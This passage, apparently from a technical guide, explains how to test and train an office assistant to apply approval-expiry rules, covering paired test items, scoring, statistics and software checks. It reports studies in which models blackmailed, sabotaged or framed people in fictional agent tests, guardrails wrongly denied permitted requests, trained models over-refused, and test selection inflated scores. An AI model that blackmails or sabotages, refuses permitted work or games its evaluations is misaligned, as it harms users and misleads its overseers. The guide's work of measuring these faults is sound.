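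The checker should also separate a refusal from an answer it can't read. In one of Jing and colleagues' experiments, a guardrail based on Qwen3.5-9B stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but only 22 of these were real denials. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answer. The guardrail also let through just 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the software forced the answers into a readable format, the guardrail still stopped every forbidden operation and let through 71 of the permitted ones.

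### Why the battery must be fixed before training

The last step in building the battery is to finalize the items, checkers and pass mark before training begins. Varshney and Yadav did this for StateWise and reported the cases where their method missed a pass mark.

Using the battery to choose between versions of a model can raise the score without improving the model elsewhere. In *CogRSI*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model write and revise short rules for working out what characters in a story know, without changing the model's weights. In one version of the experiment, a program accepted a new rule if it raised accuracy on ordinary questions by a set margin and lost no more than three of 96 test pairs, or if it gained at least six pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. With rules chosen this way, the model completed 96.4% of new pairs from the same generator, compared with 91.2%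 for rules chosen only by accuracy on ordinary questions. On 800 pairs from another source, the scores were 96.6% and 96.8% respectively, so including pairs in the selection had helped only with pairs of the same kind.

A developer who picks the checkpoint that scores highest on the battery risks the same result. Decisions during training should be based on a separate set of pairs, built from other scenarios.

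### What to compare the trained model with

The trained model's score alone doesn't show that training helped, because the model might have scored as well before. The table lists five versions to test, with invented results for the 40 flip pairs about expiry.

| Version | What it helps to show | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | What the model could do before training | 6 |
| Backbone with the rule in its prompt | Whether a written rule would have been enough | 22 |
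| Trained model | What training achieved | 30 |
| Trained model, given the correct state | Whether the remaining errors come from working out the state | 38 |
| Model trained on shuffled labels | Whether practice with the format explains the gain | 5 |

A sentence in the prompt could have produced most of the improvement from 6 to 30, so the relevant gain from training is from 22 to 30. If the finished product will have the rule in its prompt, the trained model should also be tested with the rule in its prompt for a fair comparison.

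The developer shuffles the labels by swapping the two correct responses in a random half of the training flip pairs, much as Varshney and Yadav did with their preference pairs. The facts then no longer predict which response is right. Beating a model trained on these labels is only a minimum requirement, because the shuffled labels may teach that model to ignore the facts and so make it worse than the backbone.

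When supplying the correct state, the developer should give the fact and leave the decision to the model. For example, the developer could write "The link stopped working on 10 June" but not "Don't send the link", which gives away the answer. When Choi and colleagues gave four models only short summaries, the models completed between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted source also told the models whether to allow the action, they completed 15 or 16. This shows only that the models could use a decision made for them. In a sham version, the extra message looked the same but contained no information from the records. No model completed any pairs with it, so the extra message alone didn't explain the improvement.

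In another of their experiments, two models read about a series of grants and revocations, kept their own notes, and then had to apply one more revocation. They completed 57 and 61 of 96 pairs using their notes, and 94 and 88 when given an exact record of the grants, so most of the errors seem to have come from keeping track of the state. In the tests with expiring grants, Gemma's notes contained what it needed for 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

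### Finding the cause of a failure

With these comparisons and the tracking questions, a developer can usually tell whether availability, tracking or obedience is the problem. It also helps to do one more run after adding any raw fact that was missing from the conversation, such as the current time. "Low" and "high" in the table refer to the share of complete pairs.

| Tracking questions | Actions | Actions with the raw fact added | Actions with the correct state supplied | Likely problem |
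|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | High | Availability |
| Low | Low | Low | High | Tracking |
| High | Low | Low | High | Tracking, unless someone asks |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Obedience |

A developer can tell an availability failure from a tracking failure by adding the raw fact. If the assistant starts sending links correctly once its messages carry dates, it could already do the calculation. If the dates make no difference but adding "The link stopped working on 10 June" does, the assistant probably can't work out from the dates whether the link still works.

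In the third row, the assistant answers correctly when asked about the link but doesn't seem to work it out before acting. A tester with only the tracking questions and the actions would mistake this for disobedience. Stating the fact just before the request doesn't perfectly separate the two problems, because it also makes the fact harder to ignore, which could help an assistant with an obedience problem.

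Real results will usually be a mixture. In the invented results, supplying the state raised complete pairs from 30 to 38, so failures of obedience make up at most a few of the ten. The developer should still look at the individual items, because a model can track the state correctly in one scenario and act correctly in a different one.

### Scoring pairs as well as items

A pair counts as complete only if the model answers both items correctly. The table shows what simple strategies would score when there are two possible actions.

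| Strategy | Items | Flip pairs | Hold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always ask | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Send if the message begins with "Send" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Follow the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Item accuracy can't distinguish the four bad strategies. A strategy that ignores the state and responds the same way to identical requests never gets both items in a flip pair right. Hold pairs then show whether the model is reacting to the wording.

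If a is the share of correct items and c the share of complete pairs, then for any a of at least 50%,

2a − 1 ≤ c ≤ a

If an assistant answers 75% of the items in 40 pairs correctly, it gets 20 of the 80 items wrong. Those errors could fall two to a pair, leaving 30 pairs (75%) with both answers correct, or all in different pairs, leaving only 20 (50%). If a developer reports only the 75% item accuracy, readers can't tell where the assistant falls in the range from half to three quarters of situations handled correctly in both states.

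Flip pairs and hold pairs need separate scores, because a combined score can look acceptable while the model fails most of the flip pairs, in which a fact changes the answer. Zheng and colleagues used both kinds, calling hold pairs "same pairs", and counted a pair as complete in the same way. On 400 pairs that required the model to infer a character's belief from an action, it completed about 68% overall but only 37.2% of the flip pairs. If half of the set were flip pairs, the model must have completed almost 99% of the hold pairs.

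### Needless questions

A developer also needs to know which half of a flip pair the assistant got wrong. The assistant fails the pair if it sends a dead link or asks about a working one, but these errors cause different problems for users. The report on a battery should therefore count unauthorised actions and needless questions separately.

If a battery counts only wrong approvals, a stricter model can look more useful than it is. Jing and colleagues tested GPT-OSS Safeguard on 1,215 requests with written access policies, and it wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted ones. Requiring both GPT-OSS Safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B to approve each request removed the only incorrect approval Qwen3.5-27B made alone, but blocked 171 more permitted requests.

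*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) combines the two errors in one score for each pair:

C = (1 − D)A

D is 1 if the agent carries out the prohibited action, and A is 1 if it completes the permitted one. Otherwise, each is 0. An agent that blocks everything has D = 0 and A = 0, so it scores 0. But a crash on the prohibited item also gives D = 0 and counts as a success on that item. For the office assistant, the checker should therefore also check that the assistant asks the right person a question whenever that is the correct response.

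### How much uncertainty remains

Even a well-built battery gives only an estimate. For a share p of n complete pairs, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table shows how the range narrows as the number of pairs grows.

| Complete pairs | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
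| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 90 of 120 | 75% | 67% to 82% |

The ten pairs for one combination of rule, domain and phrasing are too few for firm conclusions. The 40 pairs for one rule are enough to distinguish a good result from a poor one, but not 75% from 80%.

These intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but the 40 expiry pairs aren't quite independent because they come from 20 scenarios, each in two phrasings. If both phrasings always succeed or fail together, the developer in effect has 15 successes out of 20, and the interval widens to between 53% and 89%. The problem gets worse if a developer makes ten scenarios by changing only the names in a template, because the assistant may pass or fail all ten for the same reason. Jing and colleagues therefore keep all the contexts from one scenario together in their analysis, and Zheng and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling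 whole stories instead of single questions.

Comparing two versions of the assistant requires a paired test, because both versions answer the same items. McNemar's exact test uses only the pairs on which they differ. If the trained model completes b pairs that the backbone fails, and fails c pairs that the backbone completes, with c the smaller number, then

p = 2 × (probability of at most c heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin)

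The same totals can give different p-values, depending on how many pairs were gained and lost. If training raises the number of complete pairs from 22 to 30 by gaining nine and losing one, p = 0.02; if it gains twelve and loses four, p = 0.08. The second outcome is weaker evidence of an improvement, and the developer should look closely at the four lost pairs. If the two phrasings of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, both p-values are too low, and resampling whole scenarios is safer.

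Testing three rules gives three chances of a lucky result. To account for this, Choi and colleagues use Holm's correction with McNemar's test. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. With three rules, a smallest p-value of 0.021 becomes 0.064, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

These calculations don't cover differences between training runs, so the developer should train the assistant with several seeds. Results can also vary without retraining. Varshney and Yadav found that their backbone's scores moved by a few points between test runs, even though they always chose the most likely token, so they compared only models tested in the same run.

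### Tests that are too easy

If the backbone already passes nearly everything, a battery can't show whether training helped. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) ran into this problem when testing whether a file about a named expert changes an agent's decisions. In one test, the agent found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in engineering tasks under every condition, including without a file. In a second test, with 16 new decisions, every condition scored between 94% and 100%. Statistical tests ruled out a difference of ten points in the engineering tasks, but the agent without a file had only three to five points left to gain. The results therefore don't show whether the files would help with harder decisions.

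For the office assistant, the backbone with the rule in its prompt has to fail at least six of the 40 pairs before even a perfect trained model can bring p below 0.05 on McNemar's test. If the backbone completes 38 pairs, a perfect model can gain only two, and p would be 0.5.

A developer can check in advance whether the scenarios are too easy by testing the backbone on a few drafts for each rule. If they are, harder versions might put more messages between the approval and the request, or add a second approval that doesn't apply. Keeping only the items that the backbone fails would be a mistake, because if it gets some items right half the time by luck, those it failed once will score about 50% on the next run without any training. It is better to make the whole type of scenario harder, finalize the battery, and then run the backbone again.

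### What a passed battery leaves open

If the trained assistant completes all 120 flip pairs, the Wilson interval runs from 97% to 100%. Even if the pairs are independent, the assistant could still fail about 3% of situations like those in the battery, which could mean up to 30 mistakes a month for an office that handles 1,000 such requests in that time.

The estimate covers only the kinds of facts that the developer thought to vary. Zheng and colleagues checked the written rules from their experiments by translating them into code and running them on thousands of small stories. Of the rules this check could decide, 86.7% gave a wrong answer in at least one situation within their stated scope. One accepted rule treated a character who was in the room as knowing what had happened there, even if the character was asleep. It had passed the selection on 96 pairs because none of them included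 that kind of question. Fine-tuning produces no written rule to check in this way, so a similar mistake in the office assistant could go unnoticed until someone tested for it.

A perfect score also can't show that the assistant will have the facts it needs in daily use. The battery supplies a working clock and accurate records, but a real calendar may be out of date, and an owner may revoke a link after the assistant has checked it. People may also word requests in ways that neither the training data nor the battery includes. Before relying on the assistant for payments, a developer could run it on real requests without letting it act and compare its choices with the staff's.

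## Training and design choices that help the rule carry over

When the office assistant fails its flip pairs, the developer can change the training examples, the prompt or the software around the model. The right choice depends on the cause. Better examples can help an assistant that has learned to react to "please pay", but one that has no way to tell the time needs a clock.

### Matching every wording with every state

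Suppose the training data contains only the first and last rows of this table.

| Last message | Approval | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| "Please pay the Northfield invoice" | Valid | Pay |
| "Please pay the Northfield invoice" | Expired | Ask for a new approval |
| "Northfield's invoice needs paying" | Valid | Pay |
| "Northfield's invoice needs paying" | Expired | Ask for a new approval |

The wording alone predicts the action if the data contains only those two rows. When all four rows appear in equal numbers, each wording goes with each action half the time, so a model that reads only the last message can do no better than guess. By the earlier calculation, also reading the state reduces decision loss by 0.693 nats with all four rows, but doesn't reduce it with only the two.

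A developer doesn't have to replace the whole dataset. If 200 of 1,000 examples come from complete sets of four and the rest follow the old pattern, the cue is right 90% of the time, and a model can reduce its average loss by 0.325 nats by reading the state as well. The 100 examples where the cue is wrong should involve many suppliers, dates and amounts, so that they are harder to memorise.

Pairing every wording with every state removes only one cue. If a lookup returns "status: expired" in every expired case, the model can still rely on that phrase. With ten such cues, each with two values, covering every combination in both states would take 2,048 examples. A program that generates the data can avoid needing every combination by choosing each cue's value at random, independently of the state, but this works only for cues the developer has thought of.

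### Which counterexamples a model needs

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar remedy on models that answer questions about images. These models often answer confidently when the image is blank or shows something other than what the question asks about, an error called a mirage. If a model can usually guess the answer from the question alone, ordinary training hardly rewards looking at the image.

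Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question separately with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The model had to answer when shown the right image and decline when shown any of the others. To find out which examples mattered, they trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures. The mirage column covers blank and wrong images, and the last two columns cover right ones.

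| Training examples | Mirages | Needless refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| Right and blank images | 61.1% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Right, blank and chosen wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Right, blank and random wrong images | 5.8% | 24.0% | 48.4% |

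Training only on right images more than doubled the mirage rate, which is direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at noticing that its evidence is missing. The share of correct answers also rose, so a developer who measured only that would have seen an improvement. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions left its mirage rate well above the original model's. Training on blank images taught it to decline those, but it still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images. By analogy, examples with no approval might not teach the office assistant to reject an expired approval.

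Carefully choosing the wrong images, rather than picking them at random, made no clear difference to the mirage rate. For wrong images from the same field, the hardest kind, the rate was 17.0% with chosen images and 16.2% with random ones. The 95% interval for the difference (random minus chosen) was −3.4 to +1.8 percentage points. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower with the random images.

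This result may not hold for approvals. A random approval from the training data would usually name a different supplier, so a model could reject it without looking at the date. Another comparison in the same study supports using close matches. A model trained on right images and wrong ones from the same field produced mirages for 5.0% of images from other fields. When the wrong images in training came from other fields instead, the model produced mirages for 47.8% of images from the same field.

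The matched examples also helped in fields the model had not trained on. Ahmed and colleagues left each of ten fields out of training in turn and tested the model on the missing one. The average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for a model trained on all ten fields with an extra training stage. Matched examples about invoices could plausibly help the office assistant with file links too, although checking a date is a different skill from comparing an image with a question.

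The main drawback was needless refusals. Four runs of the full method on the same model, differing only in their seed, refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions. The runs with the fewest mirages refused the most, so a developer who chose a run for its low mirage count would get an overcautious model.

### Training on the reason as well as the action

With matched examples, the model still has to infer the rule from the actions. A developer can also put the reason into each response, as in "The approval ended at noon and it is now 12:10, so I need a new one." If the reason comes first, the loss becomes

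loss = −log p(reason | x) − log p(action | x, reason)

The first term rewards the model for identifying when the approval ends and what the current time is, which aren't stated in the actions alone. This could help with tracking, but it doesn't ensure that the model will obey the rule. The StateWise model often listed an instruction as withdrawn and then followed it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used reasons to correct the models' misconduct. In three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 worked as an agent in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after training on different data.

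| Further training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with correct actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The actions in the second and third rows were all correct, so something else in the responses made the difference. The reasoning is a likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Kutasov and colleagues got these responses by adding instructions about values to the system prompt, which they removed before training, and those instructions may also have changed the tone or caution of the responses.

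The advice data was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the data mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of Claude's values. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

Training on dilemmas that resembled the test lowered misconduct on the test but not in a separate, broader assessment. The model trained on advice did best in that assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

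Scores on the dilemmas also improved faster when Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning, even though the tasks never needed the tools. A developer could similarly include the office assistant's full list of tools in every training example. But these experiments concern broad ethical principles in large models, and to apply an expiry rule, a model must also use the right time and the right approval.

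### How much of the gain comes from the reason?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, built a smaller and more controlled test. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems where each solution put the final answer in a box. They then asked for things like gift advice and counted how often the model boxed its answer.

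| Sentence added to each training response | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral remark that the question belongs to a larger set | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The neutral remark produced more than half of the gain, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for it. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. The content of the reason seems to matter, because no neutral sentence came close to 94.5%, but a comparison without a neutral sentence as a control would have exaggerated its effect.

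In another version, the loss ignored the boxed answer and covered only the rest of the response. The model still boxed 97.4% of answers outside mathematics, probably because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answer tends to do so. Inserting that statement at the start of a reply during testing also made boxing more likely.

A rule that always applies carries over to new cases more easily than one that depends on the situation. If every training response began with "I check the approval before I pay", the assistant might learn to write that sentence and pay without checking. The reasons given in training responses should therefore include the facts of each case and lead to different actions when those facts differ.

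An experiment on animal welfare comes closer to testing a conditional rule, because the model was supposed to raise animal welfare only where it was relevant. After training on answers that gave explicit reasons about animals, Qwen3.5-4B showed more concern for animals on new prompts but still gave ordinary answers to coding questions. The control answers gave practical reasons instead, so the experiment compares kinds of reasons and doesn't show what happens when the training answers contain none.

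The reason probably has to come before the action. In a preliminary experiment in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught a model to transform mathematical expressions by invented rules. With eight training examples, performance improved when a sentence identifying the type of expression came before each answer. The same sentence after the answer didn't produce that improvement, and neither did similar sentences written by a language model.

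### What training on reasons can damage

The effect of training on explicit reasons depends on which model writes them. de la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B, the model being trained, each rewrite the same answers to make their reasons explicit. Training on GPT-4.1's versions taught the intended behaviour more strongly but lowered scores more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

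Mixing in ordinary requests, with the model's own answers, reduced this damage in a 32-billion-parameter model. When these examples were included from the start, the model recovered most of its lost GPQA score and kept the new behaviour. Adding them only afterwards also restored the score but weakened the behaviour.

Later training can also undo a behaviour a model has learned. de la Fuente and Conmy took two released models trained to behave well in tests like Anthropic's, and trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, one had lost 88% of its improvement. The other, which had first been trained on documents about the intended values, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a developer who later fine-tunes the office assistant for something harmless, such as a new email style, should run the whole test battery again.

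### Keeping the rule in the prompt

If a company's payment limit may change, the developer can put it in the prompt and update it by editing a line of text, whereas changing a limit learned in training requires more training. Models can also make better use of information in the prompt than of information learned in training, through an ability called in-context learning.

Lampinen and colleagues either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt, then compared how well it answered questions that required an inference. For example, given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to answer whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The words were invented so that the model couldn't have learned the answer earlier.

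The largest difference came from a test on fictional celebrities. The fine-tuning data gave some of their names before their descriptions, and the test gave a description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description said. With the documents in its prompt instead, the model was almost always right. The fine-tuned model's error resembles paying whenever "please pay" appears, because it repeated a familiar output and ignored the information that should have determined it.

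In-context learning had a smaller advantage on other tests. It helped only slightly with questions about categories for which the documents contained a single fact. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because models confused the information as the prompt got longer.

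Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by adding model-written text to the training data. They put the original data in a model's prompt and had it write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions. Fine-tuning on the larger set did better than ordinary fine-tuning and often better than in-context learning. The method takes extra computation during training but doesn't lengthen later prompts.

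To create training data for the office assistant, a model could read the policy and Monday's approval and write new examples, such as "A payment next Monday needs a new approval" or "An invoice for €2,500 is over the limit". A program should check each example before training, because the assistant would learn wrong conclusions just as easily.

The experiments tested factual inference with multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that an assistant will act on a policy in its prompt. A developer can combine the two approaches by keeping the policy in the prompt and fine-tuning the assistant to use it. The policy then needs to vary between training examples, with a limit of €1,000 in some and €5,000 in others. Otherwise, the model may learn to ignore it, as the Sokoban models did when the names of the moves never changed.

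### Giving the model a description of the state

Even with the policy in its prompt, the assistant has to work out which approvals are currently valid. A written description of the current state could save it that work. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAGMA-Bench*, where a language model directs simulated robots that sort, clean and deliver things while users interrupt tasks or change their instructions. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-20b chose the actions from either the full history or a description of the current state.

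| What the model worked from | Success compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| A paragraph written by a second copy of the model | Lower |
| A structured list updated by a second copy of the model | Lower |
| A correct list of remaining and completed goals | Higher |

A correct description therefore helps, but the models could not write a good enough one themselves. When the second copy left something out, the model choosing the actions could not recover it. Shortening the history to the last eight messages didn't work either. On missions without deliberate disruptions, it reduced success from 5.7% to 1.0%.

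Training helped but didn't remove the difficulty. Bernat and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with LoRA on about 262,000 decisions. The model's success rate rose from 2% to 73% on the shortest missions and from 0% to 22% on the longest. It succeeded on 38% of tasks of familiar kinds and 24% of tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on. Some of the gain came from learning to use the robots' commands correctly rather than from better tracking.

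For approvals, ordinary software can write the description from a database, for example "Northfield: up to €2,000, until Friday at 17:00". This avoids the omissions that the second model made. But a correct description doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it if the old instructions are still in the conversation. Varshney and Yadav saw this when they gave the original Llama model a correct list.

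### A model can depend on the form of the description

A developer who trains a model with such descriptions should keep the same form when the model is in daily use. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained Qwen models to carry out sixteen operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step, the model chose between two suggested tool calls. The full view showed the contents of every table produced so far, while the compact view showed only the contents needed for the correct next step and the names of the other tables.

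The results show how many of 50 new tasks the models completed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had three training runs for each view, and the 8-billion-parameter model had one.

| View in training | View in test | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 45, 49, 35 | 50 |
| Full | Compact | 24, 50, 46 | 50 |
| Compact | Full | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Compact | Compact | 50, 50, 50 | 49 |

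The models trained on the compact view could do the task there, but they failed completely in the full view, where the same facts appeared among others. This may be partly because the compact view had revealed which table mattered. In a separate test on 20 tasks, an adapter trained on four-step tasks completed none in the full view and seven when the prompt also named the relevant table. With the same hint in the compact view, it completed 19. The extra material in the full view therefore reduced the number of tasks completed even when the prompt identified the right table.

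A second experiment used flip pairs, in which changing one cell from −1 to +1 reversed the correct choice. The model had to remove rows with negative values if the current table contained any, and sort the table otherwise. Either call would run. The compact view always showed the current table, so the view no longer depended on the answer.

In all three runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the compact view chose correctly in both halves of all 50 pairs when tested on that view, but in only 9 pairs when tested on the full view. The model trained on the full view did so in at most three pairs when tested on that same view. The compact view's short description helped the small model learn a state-dependent rule that it didn't learn from the full view with the same amount of training, but it didn't teach the model to find the relevant fact among others.

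In a pilot with one training run, a model trained on an equal mix of the two views still completed only one task in the full view, compared with all ten in the compact view. The pattern also depends on the task. When Nie and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, compact descriptions improved individual decisions in both views. A developer who changes the layout of the approvals list, or adds expired approvals to it, should therefore test the assistant again even if the rule hasn't changed.

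### What software should check

Software that can list the approvals currently in force can also check them. It is a better choice than the model for this check when the relevant fact is in a reliable record and the rule has an exact answer. The model is still needed to interpret what people write.

| Rule | Software can check | The model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Whether it is before noon in Madrid | Whether "Mara has just walked in" means that Mara is back |
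| Authority | Whether one live grant matches the payment in every field | Whether "Hold off on Northfield" withdraws an approval |
| Reference | Whether a meeting with this identifier exists and the user may cancel it | Which meeting "it" refers to |

Such a check works even if the model has learned the wrong rule. If the assistant reacts to "please pay" and sends the Northfield payment at 12:10, the payment service can refuse it and return the reason. The assistant can then ask the manager for a new approval.

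When software rejects an invalid action, the model still has to find the right one. In the table tasks, software rejected any call that didn't fit the current step and gave the reason. A 27-billion-parameter model without special training finished 16 of 20 tasks in the full view, although the software rejected at least one call in every task. It needed 22.8 calls on average for sixteen operations. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the compact view kept making invalid calls in the full view until it reached the limit of 32, and finished none of its 50 tasks. An office assistant that failed this way would leave authorised payments unmade, even though the software stopped it from making unauthorised ones.

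Training can be worthwhile even when a filter blocks errors equally well. Ahmed and colleagues compared their trained model with an untrained one behind a filter that estimated whether the image matched the question. Both produced mirages for 6.0% of the invalid images, but the trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the filtered one, because a filter can't replace a wrong answer with a right one. The filter also blocked some valid questions. An exact check on an expiry date shouldn't block valid payments in this way, provided that the record is right.

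Checks on identifiers catch fewer mistakes than checks on dates. If the assistant confuses the budget review with the supplier call, an identifier check won't catch the error, because both meetings exist and the user is allowed to cancel either. The software can catch more if each tool call must include the meeting's expected title and time. If the user has swapped the times of the two meetings and the assistant missed the change, it would try to cancel "budget review, 10:00". The software would refuse, because the calendar has the budget review at 14:00. It would still accept a tool call that correctly described the wrong meeting. To catch that error, the assistant can name the meeting and ask the user to confirm, which adds a message.

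The record itself may depend on the model's judgement. If the manager writes "You can pay Northfield until noon" and the model records midnight, the software will enforce the wrong deadline. To prevent this, the manager could enter the approval in a form or confirm the recorded version. A developer could require the manager's confirmation before the model records a new approval or extends an old one, but let the model suspend an approval on its own reading of a message. Wrongly suspending an approval leads to a question, whereas missing a withdrawal may lead to a payment the manager no longer approves.
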